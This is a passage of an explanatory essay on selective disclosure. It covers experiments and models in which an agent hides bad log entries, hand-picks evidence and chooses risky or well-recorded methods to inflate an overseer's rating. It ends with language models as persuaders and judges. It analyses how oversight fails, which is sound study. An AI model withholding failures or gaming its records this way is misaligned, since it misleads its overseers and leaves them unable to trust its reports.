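The explanation is that a late report raises the overseer's estimate of the reading it has not seen. Suppose that an agent with a single reading on the first day reports it if it is above 30, and that by the second day the overseer expects a missing reading to be about 40. An agent that reported a high pressure reading on the first day could have been holding back a temperature reading of 35 since then. If an agent reported nothing until the second day, it can't have had only a 35 on the first day, because it would have reported it. A late report therefore rules out some hidden readings between 30 and 40, which raises the estimate because they are all below it.

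Agents have a second reason to wait, which is that a better reading may arrive overnight and they can then report that one and withhold the first. They therefore report less on the first day than they would if there were no second day. Agents who care more about the first day's rating report more, and Guttman and colleagues expect the same of managers whose firms are about to issue shares or may soon be taken over. Reporting one reading early is also risky, because the rating drifts down if no second report follows. As time passes, the agent is more likely to have received the second reading, so the overseer has more reason to suspect that the agent is hiding it.

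Guttman and colleagues prove the result for equilibria in which the two kinds of reading are interchangeable and a higher reported reading always earns a higher rating. They show that such an equilibrium exists when quality follows a bell curve and each reading has less than a 95% chance of arriving on a given day. Their examples are drug companies with trial results and firms with patent news, which often choose when to announce. A maintenance log that timestamped each entry would show the overseer when the agent could first have reported each reading it eventually reported, which investors in the model can't see.

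## Overseers who do not read silence as bad news

The calculations so far assume that the overseer knows why an agent might stay silent and lowers the rating accordingly. People may not do this. Economists have tested this by paying volunteers to play the agent and the overseer. In the laboratory, they can make sure that evidence always exists and costs nothing to show, so silence has no innocent explanation.

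Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that agents reported favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many overseers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they got no repeated feedback. The researchers also asked participants what they expected of each other. The agents' expectations about overseers were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those expectations, so they had not simply misunderstood the game.

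In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) measured the overseers' mistake with 414 students in New York. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and drew balls marked A, B, C or D from it.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The agent sees the urn's color and the balls. It may show the overseer some of the balls but cannot invent any. The overseer then states the chance, from 0 to 100, that the urn is red. A higher number earns the agent more, whatever the true color, while the overseer does best by stating an honest belief.

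In the simplest version, the computer draws one ball and the agent shows it or stays silent. If unraveling works, the agent shows every A, B and C. Silence then means a D, so an agent with a D can show it or not. Unraveling was only partial. Agents should have shown at least 78% of the balls drawn, but they showed 66%. When the computer drew three balls and the agent could show all three, agents showed 63% instead of at least 73%.

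Farina and colleagues compared the overseers' guesses with the best possible guesses, given how the agents actually behaved. After silence, guesses were about 10 points too high in the one-ball version and 15 points too high in the three-ball version, though complete silence was rare there. When agents showed everything they had, guesses were 5 points too high with one ball and, if anything, slightly too low with three.

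An agent may also report on one aspect of a job and keep quiet about another. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment in which agents had either one or two attributes they could disclose. Agents with two disclosed more unfavorable information, because they expected overseers who saw only one attribute to be more suspicious about the other. The overseers did not become more suspicious. Expecting suspicion can therefore lead agents to disclose bad news even when that suspicion is absent, though perhaps only until they discover their mistake.

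### When the agent has more evidence than it can show

In the other versions of the urn game, the computer drew 10 or 50 balls and the agent could show only one or three. Silence almost disappeared. Agents filled at least 95% of the places they had, mostly with their best balls.

This changes how much evidence a ball provides. If the computer draws a single ball and it is an A, the chance that the urn is red is 45/(45 + 10), or 82%. Overseers who saw an A in this version guessed 82 on average. With 50 balls, even a yellow urn yields at least one A 99.5% of the time. If every agent showed its best ball, an A would provide almost no evidence and the right guess would be about 50. Overseers guessed 64, so they had understood that the agent was choosing which ball to show but had not adjusted enough.

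A guess somewhat above 50 was justified, because not every agent took advantage of being able to choose which balls to show. Farina and colleagues call a minority of agents "deception averse". These agents showed their best balls when the urn was red, but when it was yellow they held back the As and often showed their worst balls. In the version with three places and 50 balls, they made up 17% of agents and earned an average of 51 points a round, compared with 65 for agents who played close to the theory. Their choices made the balls shown more informative than the theory predicts. Even allowing for that, the overseers' guesses were 10 to 12 points too high in the two versions with 50 balls.

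Overseers made errors of similar size after silence and after hand-picked evidence, but hand-picked evidence caused more error overall because they saw it far more often. Silence occurred in about a third of rounds in the one-ball version, while nearly everything the overseer saw in the 50-ball version was hand-picked. The correlation between the overseers' guesses and the true color was 0.59 when agents could show three balls out of three, but only 0.15 when they could show three out of 50. An overseer who interpreted the agents' choices correctly would have reached 0.39 in the 50-ball version.

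Forcing agents to fill every place would change little in the versions with many balls, because agents already fill nearly all of them. Farina and colleagues simulated the effect in the one-ball version, where silence is common. The correlation stayed at 0.32 if overseers interpreted each ball as before, and rose to 0.34 if they interpreted the balls better. The gain is small partly because a deception-averse agent sometimes hides a good ball from a yellow urn, and a rule against silence would force the agent to show that misleading ball.

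### Why people overlook missing evidence

Overseers in these games might be misjudging the agent's motives. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, replaced the agent with a computer program that hid evidence by a rule that participants knew. They had to answer questions about the rule correctly before they could start.

The task was to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. A participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The program then revealed the remaining numbers that agreed with the guess, adding some that disagreed if fewer than three agreed. In one task the first number was 150, so most participants guessed "above", and the program revealed 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, and such numbers average 70. The best estimate was therefore

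(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110.

The four visible numbers average 130. A control group, whose screens also showed a 70 in place of each missing number, gave estimates averaging 110. Participants who saw only the four numbers gave estimates averaging 119, about halfway between the two.

Few participants consistently corrected only partway for the missing numbers. About half followed a stable rule across tasks, and 87% of those either corrected fully or ignored the missing numbers completely. The rest were less consistent, but on average they also overlooked missing numbers.

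Enke's further experiments suggest that participants never thought of the missing numbers. In one, the program randomly chose which numbers to reveal, so participants had no bias to correct and only needed to count each missing number as 100. They ignored the missing numbers about as often as before. In another, an on-screen reminder to pay attention to the missing numbers cut the error by about half.

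Participants were more likely to forget missing numbers when the visible ones were harder to average. Enke compared tasks that used a simple set of numbers, all 70s and 130s, with tasks that used a set that was harder to average because its high values were irregular, such as 104, 128 and 148. Any missing number in these tasks had to be a 70, so correcting for it was equally easy with either set. An overseer working through a long and complicated log may therefore be especially likely to forget what is absent from it.

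The evidence on whether experience helps is mixed. Jin and colleagues found too little suspicion without repeated feedback, which suggests that feedback can help. But in Enke's experiment, participants who first did six practice tasks and learned the true answers did no better afterwards. Feedback in the urn game was more informative, because the overseer saw the urn's color and every ball the agent had after each round. Overseers grew more suspicious over the session in many versions, but they still made the errors reported above in the last 15 of 30 rounds. The overseer of a maintenance job usually learns less. It may find out months later how the machine ran, but not what the agent left out of its report.

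### How much a naive minority lets the agent hide

Game theorists have a standard way to describe such mistakes. In a cursed equilibrium, which Eyster and Rabin introduced in 2005, each player knows how often the others take each action but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. A number χ (the Greek letter chi) between 0 and 1 measures the mistake. A cursed overseer knows how often agents stay silent. But it acts as if, with probability χ, the agent's silence had nothing to do with the quality of the job. Its belief after silence is therefore

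χ × (average quality of all jobs) + (1 − χ) × (average quality of silent jobs).

At χ = 0 this is the correct belief, and at χ = 1 the overseer learns nothing from silence. If the agent has many raters and cares about their average rating, the same formula describes a group in which a share χ is fully naive and the rest interpret silence correctly. Enke's results fit the mixed group better, since most people with a stable rule were at one of these two extremes.

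Suppose that every maintenance job leaves an entry, reporting is free, and quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Without naive raters, everything would come out. With them, the agent withholds jobs below some threshold T. Naive raters give silence a 50, and the others give it T/2, the average quality of the withheld jobs. An agent whose job is exactly at the threshold gets the same average rating whether it reports or not, so

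T = χ × 50 + (1 − χ) × T/2.

Solving for T gives

T = 100χ / (1 + χ).

If a quarter of the raters are naive, the agent hides every job below 20. The sophisticated raters give silence a 10, which is correct on average, and the naive ones give it a 50, so the average rating for silence is 20. The chain of inferences still leads the agent to report most jobs, because even a naive rater gives an 80 to a job that the agent proves is an 80.

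| Share of naive raters | The agent hides jobs below | Share of missing entries that would have the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 9 | 1% |
| 25% | 20 | 6.25% |
| 50% | 33 | 25% |
| 100% | 50 | 100% |

The last column uses the previous section's formula for incomplete logs, with no naive raters. Comparing the two formulas shows that when a share χ of raters is naive, the agent can hide the same range of qualities as when the log misses a share χ² of jobs. A few naive raters therefore disrupt unraveling less than a few gaps in the log do. When one rater in a hundred is naive, the agent hides only jobs with quality below 1, compared with jobs below 9 when the log misses one job in a hundred.

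Naive raters, unlike gaps, let the agent gain on average by withholding. When a quarter of raters are naive, the average rating is 52, while the average quality is still 50. The two extra points come entirely from naive raters, who overrate silent jobs by 40 points.

The urn game gives a rough idea of χ's size. If silence in the one-ball version always meant a D, the right guess would be 18, while a naive overseer would guess 50. An average error of 10 points is about 0.3 of that difference, which would put χ near 0.3. At that value, the maintenance agent would hide jobs below 23. This is only an illustration, since agents in the experiment did not hide only Ds. Farina and colleagues find that a mix of naive and sophisticated overseers can explain the pattern of errors across their versions, including the errors after hand-picked evidence.

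### Films, salad dressing and restaurants

Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know what people believe about a missing report, so they look at what people buy. Film distributors sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first. If audiences took this as a sign of a bad film, the distributor would gain little by doing so. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found that such films earned more at the US box office than otherwise similar films that critics had seen in advance. This fits partial unraveling, because distributors show most films to critics, but part of the audience seems not to infer low quality from a missing review. The comparison is observational, though, and the difference may arise because distributors withhold films whose audiences pay little attention to critics.

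The salad dressing market also fits partial unraveling. Before US law required nutrition labels, low-fat dressings generally had them, while many fattier ones did not. Mathios found in 2000 that the fattiest dressings lost sales after labels became mandatory. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabeled bottles, they would have had no reason to switch.

Restaurant hygiene offers less support for unraveling. Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998, and Jin and Leslie found in 2003 that customers then responded more to differences in hygiene. If clean restaurants had already shown they were clean, the cards would have made little difference. But before the county issued a card that customers recognized, a clean restaurant may have stayed silent because its cleanliness was hard to prove. Farina and colleagues count both the food labels and the hygiene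 cards as evidence of excessive concealment.

### Language models in both roles

Researchers have begun to run similar games with language models. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models play a court that hears the prosecution's evidence in three rounds, with cases taken from historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Without special instructions, the larger models changed their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and the smaller ones did so less reliably. The court eventually saw all the evidence in every case, so the experiment did not test what models infer from silence.

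Cheng and colleagues also told the models to update their beliefs by particular rules, which large models could follow approximately. One of the rules mixes the original belief with the correct updated one, as the formula for a cursed overseer does, although it applies to all evidence, not only to silence. Researchers might therefore be able to use language models as stand-ins for partly naive overseers.

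Silence matters more in the game that *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces for pairs of language models. One model describes a job candidate, an insurance claim or a used car, and may leave things out. The other can check some of the statements, within a limited budget, and then estimates every attribute, including those the first model omitted. Mahmud and colleagues measure how the second model treats omissions with a "pessimism" score, the amount by which its estimates of the omitted attributes fall below those attributes' averages. A fully naive overseer would score zero. The ideal score is below the maximum, because the game penalizes the first model for each statement, so an omission may only mean that the statement was not worth the penalty.

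An overseer can notice an omission and still misinterpret it. In an example from Mahmud and colleagues, an insurance claim reports a lab test and stresses the patient's symptoms but omits the risk factors. The model screening the claim detects the gap but wrongly treats it as a sign of severe complaints, so it assesses the claim too favorably. In tournaments among five models, the best persuaders were often worse judges. Giving the judging models a written summary of strategies that had worked in earlier games made them harder to mislead.

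## Choosing actions because they produce good entries

So far, the agent has only chosen what to report about a finished job. It also chooses how to do the job, and if it can hide its failures, it may prefer a method that fails often, provided the successes look good enough. Selective generation means choosing an action because of the entries it is likely to leave. Ben-Porath and colleagues study it using Dye's model, in which the log is incomplete and the overseer interprets silence correctly, so the agent cannot benefit from naive raters.

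### A safe method and a risky one

Their opening example, with the quality values multiplied by ten, gives the maintenance agent two methods. The safe method always produces quality 40. The risky one produces 60 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 30, so the safe method is the first best. Half of all jobs leave an entry (q = 0.5), and the agent cares only about its rating (α = 0).

Suppose the overseer expects the safe method. Silence then means only that the log has a gap, so x̂, the rating for silence, is 40. If the agent secretly switches to the risky method, it still gets a 40 whenever the job leaves no entry. When there is an entry, the agent shows a 60 or hides a 0, and hiding the 0 earns it another 40. Its average rating is

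0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40) = 45.

The switch raises the average rating by five points but lowers average quality by ten, so an overseer who expected the safe method would be wrong.

Now suppose the overseer expects the risky method. Over a hundred nights, the agent reports a 60 on 25 and is silent on 75. The silent nights consist of 25 unrecorded 60s, 25 unrecorded 0s and 25 hidden 0s, so x̂ is 20. The agent's average rating is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30. Going back to the safe method would also average 30, because the agent would report a 40 on half the nights and get a 20 for silence on the other half. The agent therefore has no reason to change, and Ben-Porath and colleagues show that this is the only equilibrium.

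The ratings and the work both average 30, so the ratings are accurate on average, but the gamble leaves both sides ten points worse off. The agent would gladly promise to use the safe method, but the overseer cannot see which method it uses, and if the overseer believed the promise, the agent would have a reason to break it.

### Why the option to hide rewards risk

When a job has quality x, the agent's expected payoff is

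αx + (1 − α)[(1 − q)x̂ + q max{x, x̂}],

where max{x, x̂} is the larger of the two numbers. The agent gets its true quality or the rating for silence, whichever is higher, whenever the log gives it the choice.

This payoff rises slowly with quality up to x̂ and faster above it. With α = 0.2 and q = 0.5, an extra point of quality adds 0.2 to the payoff below x̂ and 0.6 above it. An outcome ten points better than x̂ therefore raises the payoff by six points, while one ten points worse lowers it by only two. A payoff with this shape is called convex, and it means the agent benefits on average from more variable outcomes. A stock option has the same shape. Its holder profits if the price rises and can let the option lapse if it falls, so the option is worth more when the price is volatile.

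To confirm that the choice over reporting causes the problem, Ben-Porath and colleagues consider a log that sends every entry straight to the overseer. It still has gaps, but the agent can no longer hide anything. An action's expected payoff is then

αE[x] + (1 − α)[qE[x] + (1 − q)x̂].

The agent cannot change x̂ by secretly switching, so it maximizes this payoff by choosing the action with the highest average quality. In the example, an agent that switched from the safe method to the risky one would average 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 35, a loss of five points. The only exception is when α and q are both 0, because then the agent's action doesn't affect its payoff.

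This benchmark assumes that the overseer rates only the job the agent did. An overseer may also look at what the agent considered and rejected. In *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), a manager develops several possible projects and carries out one of them, knowing that others will judge the choice in hindsight. In one example, an established project pays 4 in either of two situations, and a novel one pays 8 in one and 0 in the other. If the manager develops both and carries out the established one, the rejected project may later look like a missed opportunity. Requiring the manager to disclose rejected projects can therefore discourage the manager from developing the novel one at all. Such an agent becomes too cautious, unlike the agent that hides its failures, which takes too many risks.

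### Methods with the same average

The safe and risky methods differ in average quality as well as in risk. Theorem 1 of *Disclosure and Choice* isolates the effect of risk by comparing methods with the same average. Suppose a steady method produces a 50 on 90% of nights, a 0 on 5% and a 100 on 5%. A bold method produces a 50 on half the nights, a 0 on a quarter and a 100 on a quarter. Both average 50.

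A job's shortfall is the number of points by which it scores below a given threshold, or zero if it reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 40, only jobs that score 0 fall short, each by 40 points, so the average shortfall is 2 for the steady method and 10 for the bold one. Ben-Porath and colleagues call one method "strongly riskier" than another if both have the same average score and the first has a larger average shortfall at every threshold between 0 and 100. Under their theorem, the agent never chooses the less risky of two such methods in any equilibrium.

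The proof rests on the identity

E[max{x, x̂}] = E[x] + (average shortfall below x̂).

An agent that can replace a bad result with x̂ recovers the amount by which the result falls short of x̂. If two methods have the same average result, the agent therefore prefers the one with the larger shortfall. When q is 0.5 and the overseer expects the bold method, x̂ is 40. At α = 0.3, the agent's payoff is 50 from the bold method and 47.2 from the steady one.

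Because the preference is strict, the agent will also accept somewhat lower quality to take more risk. Suppose the steady method improves, producing a 0 on only 1% of nights and a 100 on 9%. Its average rises to 54, but the agent's reward for using it is still only 49.2, so the agent keeps using the bold method.

The theorem requires α to be below 1 and q to be strictly between 0 and 1. All available methods must also have the same best and worst possible outcomes, which ensures that x̂ falls where the two methods differ. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that the result also holds if every job leaves an entry but reporting has a small cost.

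The incentive to use a method is especially fragile when its result is guaranteed. An agent that cares only about its rating can stick to a method that always yields 40 only if no other method ever yields more. Even a method that yields 41 on one night in a thousand and 0 on all the others gives the agent a reason to switch, since it can hide the 0s. But with q = 0.5, it would use such a terrible method only about once in 80,000 nights in equilibrium, because even that slight suspicion lowers x̂ enough to remove the advantage of switching.

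Imprecise evidence can keep an agent using a method like this. Suppose the gauge is sometimes wrong and the overseer is certain that the agent used the method that always yields 40. If the agent switches and shows a reading of 60, the overseer will blame the gauge and keep the rating at 40, so the agent gains nothing by switching. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that this depends on the overseer's certainty. When every method could produce the same range of outcomes, a precise enough reading still moves the overseer's belief close to the truth, and small errors in the gauge make little difference.

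### How much quality the overseer can lose

Theorem 2 gives the smallest share of the first best that the agent can produce in any equilibrium, whatever methods it can choose from:

[α + (1 − α)q] / [α + (1 − α)q(2 − q)].

For a given α above 0, this share is lowest when q = √α/(1 + √α), where it equals (1 + √α)/2.

| Weight on the true outcome α | Most harmful evidence probability q | Lowest share of the first best |
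|---|---|---|
| 0 | just above 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 55% |
| 0.04 | 0.17 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 75% |
| 0.64 | 0.44 | 90% |
| 1 | any | 100% |

When α = 0 and the agent always uses the same method, the 50% follows from comparing that method with the best one available. Let U be the average quality of the agent's method and V that of the best method. The agent could switch to the best method and show every entry worth showing, so the average of max{x, x̂} under the best method cannot exceed its average under the agent's method. The average under the best method is at least V. The average under the agent's method is at most U + x̂, because neither x nor x̂ can be negative. Silence never raises the overseer's estimate of quality, so x̂ is at most U. Therefore V ≤ U + x̂ ≤ 2U.

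A long shot comes close to this limit. Suppose a safe method always yields 18, while the long shot yields 100 on one night in ten and 0 on the rest, for an average of 10. Only one job in ten leaves an entry. If the overseer expects the long shot, x̂ is about 9.1, because most nights without a report are also nights without an entry. When there is an entry to show or hide, the long shot gives the agent an average payoff of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 9.1 = 18.2, slightly more than the safe method's 18, so the agent keeps using it. The overseer sees a report about once in a hundred nights and gets work that averages 10, when the safe method would have yielded 18 every time.

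The guarantee measures quality from the worst possible outcome, which the examples set at 0. If a failed job could destroy the machine, at a loss of 1,000 points, and the first best were 40, the guarantee would ensure only that the agent's work reaches half the distance from −1,000 to 40, which is −480. If the possible damage has no limit, the guarantee puts no limit on the loss.

Making the agent care more about the true outcome always improves this worst case, but it can make a particular equilibrium worse. Suppose the agent chooses at random between the best method and a worse one that more often gives it a good result to show. If α rises, the agent would prefer the best method at the old x̂. For the agent to be indifferent again, x̂ has to fall, which hurts the best method more because that method more often ends with the agent reporting nothing. But x̂ falls only if the overseer expects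 the agent to use the best method less often. In equilibrium the agent does use it less often, and average quality drops. The effect is small in the example Ben-Porath and colleagues construct, because the methods' average qualities differ by less than 3%.

### Why better records can make the work worse

If the agent puts some weight on the true outcome, it chooses the first best both when no job leaves an entry (q = 0) and when every job does (q = 1). When q = 0, the agent cannot influence its rating, so even a small concern for the true outcome decides its choice. When q = 1, unraveling leads the agent to report every entry, so its rating is accurate and it has no reason to gamble.

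Between these extremes, the agent often has a result to report, and when it reports nothing, the overseer can still attribute this to gaps in the log. The table gives the average quality of the agent's work when it can choose between the original safe method (quality 40) and risky method (60 or 0).

| Evidence probability q | Average quality if α = 0 | Average quality if α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | anywhere from 30 to 40 | 40 |
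| 0.25 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 36 |
| 0.75 | 35 | 37.3 |
| 0.9 | 38 | 38.8 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |

At α = 0.2, raising q from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the average quality of the work by four points. When the overseer expects the safe method, an agent that switches to the risky one loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 points through lower true quality and gains 0.8 × 10q points through higher ratings. Once q is above 0.25, the gain exceeds the loss and the agent takes the risk on some nights. At q = 0.5, it does so on 40% of nights. The overseer allows for this by lowering x̂ to 30, which makes the two methods equally rewarding for the agent. As q rises further, the overseer becomes more suspicious of silence and the agent takes the risk less often.

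*The Effect of Voluntary Disclosure on Investment Inefficiency* (Guttman and Meng, 2021) also finds the most harm at intermediate values of q, but for a different reason. In the paper's model, a manager chooses a project, may learn how productive it is, and then decides how much to invest. Suppose a safe project has a productivity of 50 and a risky one is equally likely to have any productivity from 0 to 100. A manager who learns the productivity invests the right amount, and either project yields 50 on average. A manager who learns nothing still gets 50 from the safe project but only about 44 from the risky one, because the investment is often too large or too small.

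By Guttman and Meng's formulas, a manager with q = 0.5 who cares equally about the share price and the eventual cash flow always chooses the risky project, which lowers the average cash flow from 50 to about 47. As q rises, the manager is at least as willing to take the risk, and often more willing, but the risk does less damage because the manager is less often uninformed. Unlike in the maintenance example, then, good records in this model reduce the harm from gambling but not the gambling itself.

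### Prevention and visible repairs

Some work produces more entries than other work. A technician who replaces a broken pump can report the part replaced and the time the machine restarted, while one who keeps the pump from breaking may have nothing to report. Repenning and Sterman (2001) titled their article on improving how companies work *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*.

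Theorem 6 compares two methods that produce the same mix of good and bad jobs but differ in how often they leave an entry. If quality varies and α is below 1, the agent never chooses the method that leaves fewer entries, because each entry gives it the choice between showing and hiding. In a related result, Guttman and Meng find that managers who can work to become informed put too much effort into it, because those who learn bad news can pass for managers who learned nothing.

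A preference for well-recorded work does no harm if both methods are equally good, but it causes problems when the better method leaves fewer entries. Suppose quiet prevention always yields 40 and never leaves an entry, while a visible repair yields 20 or 0 with equal probability and always leaves one. Let α be 0.2.

An overseer who expects repairs will infer from silence that the agent is hiding a 0, so x̂ is 0. A repair has an average rating of 10 and an average true quality of 10, so its average payoff is 10. Prevention would earn 0.2 × 40 = 8 for its true quality and nothing for its rating. The agent therefore keeps doing repairs, although prevention is four times as good.

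Theorem 7 bounds this kind of loss. The agent can always switch to the best action and get a rating of at least 0, so its payoff is at least α times the first best, and no better guarantee is possible. At α = 0.2, the agent may deliver as little as 20% of the first best, compared with a minimum of 72% when all actions are equally likely to leave an entry. An agent that cares only about its rating may deliver nothing of value.

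In this example, however, the overseer's expectations can also sustain prevention. If the overseer expects prevention, silence is rated 40, and switching to repairs would lower the agent's payoff to 34. The agent prefers prevention as long as the overseer thinks it does prevention on more than one night in fifteen. At exactly one in fifteen, the other fourteen nights bring seven successful repairs, which the agent reports, and seven failures, which it hides. The eight silent nights then average 40/8 = 5, and at that rating prevention and repairs give the agent the same payoff.

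The agent's control over reports also affects which action it chooses. Suppose a repair leaves an entry 99% of the time and the log sends every entry straight to the overseer. The overseer then attributes a silent night to a missing entry, so x̂ is 10, the average quality of a repair. Prevention would earn 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16, and the agent would abandon repairs. If the agent can withhold entries, nearly all silent nights are failed repairs, so x̂ is about 0.2. Prevention then earns only 8.2, because the overseer rates prevention that leaves no entry as if it were probably a failed repair.

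### Voters and disaster prevention

Disaster policy is a real case of the same choice, with a government as the agent and voters as the overseer. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending with presidential election results in US counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but on average did not respond to spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total.

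They suggest several explanations. Voters may not see preparedness spending, and they cannot observe how much damage a storm would have done without it. But relief is mostly direct payments, which voters may prefer to shared benefits, and some voters may care little about the future. Election results alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports two large national surveys in which most Americans preferred prevention to relief, even when it meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention, and ballot measures to fund prevention passed as often as other measures. These results count against the idea that voters don't value prevention, and are consistent with the explanation that they seldom hear about it. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence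 that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. Some politicians may therefore not bother to publicize their prevention work, whereas an agent in the disclosure model would always report work that makes a good entry.

Voters can also get too little prevention when they know that the government is underspending on it. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, model fully rational voters who are certain that the government spends less on prevention than is good for them, yet re-elect it at very high rates. In the model, politicians have private information about their own motives. Like the overseer of the maintenance job, these voters have accurate beliefs and still get poor results.

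### The harder of two goals

A log may record separate parts of a job. Suppose the agent has to stop a leak and find an intermittent electrical fault, and each success is worth 50 points. One method stops the leak 90% of the time and finds the fault 10% of the time. Another stops the leak 80% of the time and finds the fault 20% of the time. Both methods average 50 points, and with either one, finding the fault is harder than stopping the leak. Each result leaves an entry with probability 1/2, and the agent shows its successes and hides its failures.

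If the overseer expects the second method and hears nothing about the leak, it still puts the chance that the agent stopped the leak at 67%. If it hears nothing about the fault, it puts the chance of success at only 11%. Proof of success therefore raises the overseer's estimate by 33 percentage points for the leak and 89 for the fault. The agent gains more by proving success on the fault, the harder goal, so it chooses the second method.

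Ben-Porath and colleagues call this "hitting for the fences". Their Theorem 8 covers methods with equal averages, but the agent will also accept a lower average. With α = 0, it would stay with a method that averages 46 points instead of 50, stopping the leak only 72% of the time and finding the fault 20% of the time.

A preference for risk alone does not explain this bias. If the leak is harder with one method and the fault with the other, the agent randomizes between the two, even though one is riskier. The analysis covers only equilibria in which the agent reports every success it can prove and no failures, and others may exist.

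### Tasks that an employer can measure unequally

Economists had studied a similar bias in pay schemes long before *Disclosure and Choice*. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider workers with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests did not cover. In another example, a factory worker paid for output takes poor care of the machines.

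Suppose the maintenance agent is content to work ten hours a night and does not mind how it divides them between inspection and repairs. The overseer can measure only the repairs. Let the quality of the job be 4 × (hours of inspection) × (hours of repairs), so that five hours of each gives 100. If the agent gets a flat wage, it has no reason to refuse when the overseer asks for an even split. If it also gets a bonus for repairs, however small, it spends all its time on them and quality falls to 0. The overseer should therefore pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a home contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail are essential but impossible to measure. The result holds even if the contractor does not mind risk.

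Usually an extra hour on one task displaces less than an hour on another. Suppose an hour of repairs is worth 10 points, an hour of inspection is worth 30, and each extra hour of repairs displaces half an hour of inspection. A bonus that produces another hour of repairs then gains 10 points and loses 15. If doing one task instead makes the other easier, a bonus for repairs would also lead to more inspection, so the overseer should pay a larger bonus.

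The distortion remains even though the employer sees every measurement, good or bad. In Ben-Porath and colleagues' benchmark, automatic reporting achieves the first best because each entry shows the quality of the whole job. If entries show only repairs, sending all of them to the overseer will not stop a reward tied to repairs from drawing effort away from inspections.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from how firms pay and hire. The owner of a franchised fast-food restaurant keeps at least 90% of sales after royalties, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit bonus for sales or profit. They argue that a strong bonus would lead the manager to neglect the restaurant's long-term value. That value is hard to measure, and a franchise owner already has a reason to protect it. They also cite a study finding that electronics companies were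 more likely to use their own sales staff than independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. Both patterns fit the theory, though neither comes from an experiment.

When the tasks can be separated, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the measurable ones to one worker and the rest to another. The first worker can then have strong incentives without neglecting anything important. For example, one technician would do the repairs for a bonus and another would inspect the machine for a flat wage.

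*Disclosure and Incentives in Teams* (Onuchic and Ramos, 2023) shows, however, that letting any member of a team block a shared report can make the team work harder. Suppose a mechanic and an electrician share a log entry that records how well each of them did, and they forward it only if both agree. A mechanic who did well will get no credit if the electrician did badly and blocks the report, so the mechanic has a reason to help the electrician succeed. If either could send the entry alone, every result would be reported and the mechanic would no longer have that reason to help. The benefit depends on how much the two can help each other. When effort improves only a person's own results, the team works hardest if any member can report alone.

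## Choosing what to test, and how mandatory reporting changes the choice

Suppose the maintenance job is finished and its quality is fixed, but the agent does not yet know what that quality is. Any quality from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The agent can run a test of its choice on the machine before morning. If the test produces a result, the agent can show it or hide it.

*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies this choice. In one example, a PhD student sends a paper to a journal before looking for a job. The student will mention an invitation to revise the paper but keep quiet about a rejection. An employer who hears nothing cannot tell whether the journal rejected the paper, has yet to answer or never received it.

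### The test that makes silence look worst

Suppose the agent can choose between two tests. A pressure gauge shows the exact quality but works only half the time. A quick check works three-quarters of the time but shows only whether quality is above 33. The agent cares only about its rating, and the overseer finds out which test the agent ran only if the agent shows a result.

If the overseer always knew which test the agent had run, it would rate silence at 41 after the gauge and at 33 after the quick check. The average rating would be 50 with either test, by the law of iterated expectations. So the agent would have no reason to prefer one test to the other, or to pay for either.

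Now suppose the overseer cannot see which test the agent runs and expects the gauge, so it rates silence at 41. The agent runs the quick check instead. On half the nights the machine passes, and the agent shows the pass and gets a 67, the average quality of jobs above 33. On the other nights it stays silent and gets a 41, so its average rating is 54, four points more than with the gauge. But if the overseer expects the quick check, it rates silence at only 33, and switching to the gauge would lower the agent's average rating from 50 to 44. In equilibrium, the agent therefore runs the quick check.

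The argument works for any set of tests. If the overseer noticed a switch to a test with a lower x̂, it would lower the rating for silence to match, and the agent's average rating would stay at 50. Because the overseer does not notice, the agent keeps the old, higher rating whenever the new test leaves it with nothing to show. The agent can therefore gain by switching unless it already uses the test with the lowest x̂, so it ends up with that test and the lowest rating for silence. DeMarzo and colleagues call this the "minimum principle" and see it as a generalization of unraveling.

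This doesn't help the agent, since its average rating is 50 whichever test it runs. Yet if the overseer expects it to run the quick check, the agent would give up as many as 17 points to do so, because it would be rated 33 without a result to show. If running the check means giving up more than about 8 points, there is also an equilibrium in which the agent never tests and the overseer rates silence at 50.

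### Why the pass mark ends up too low

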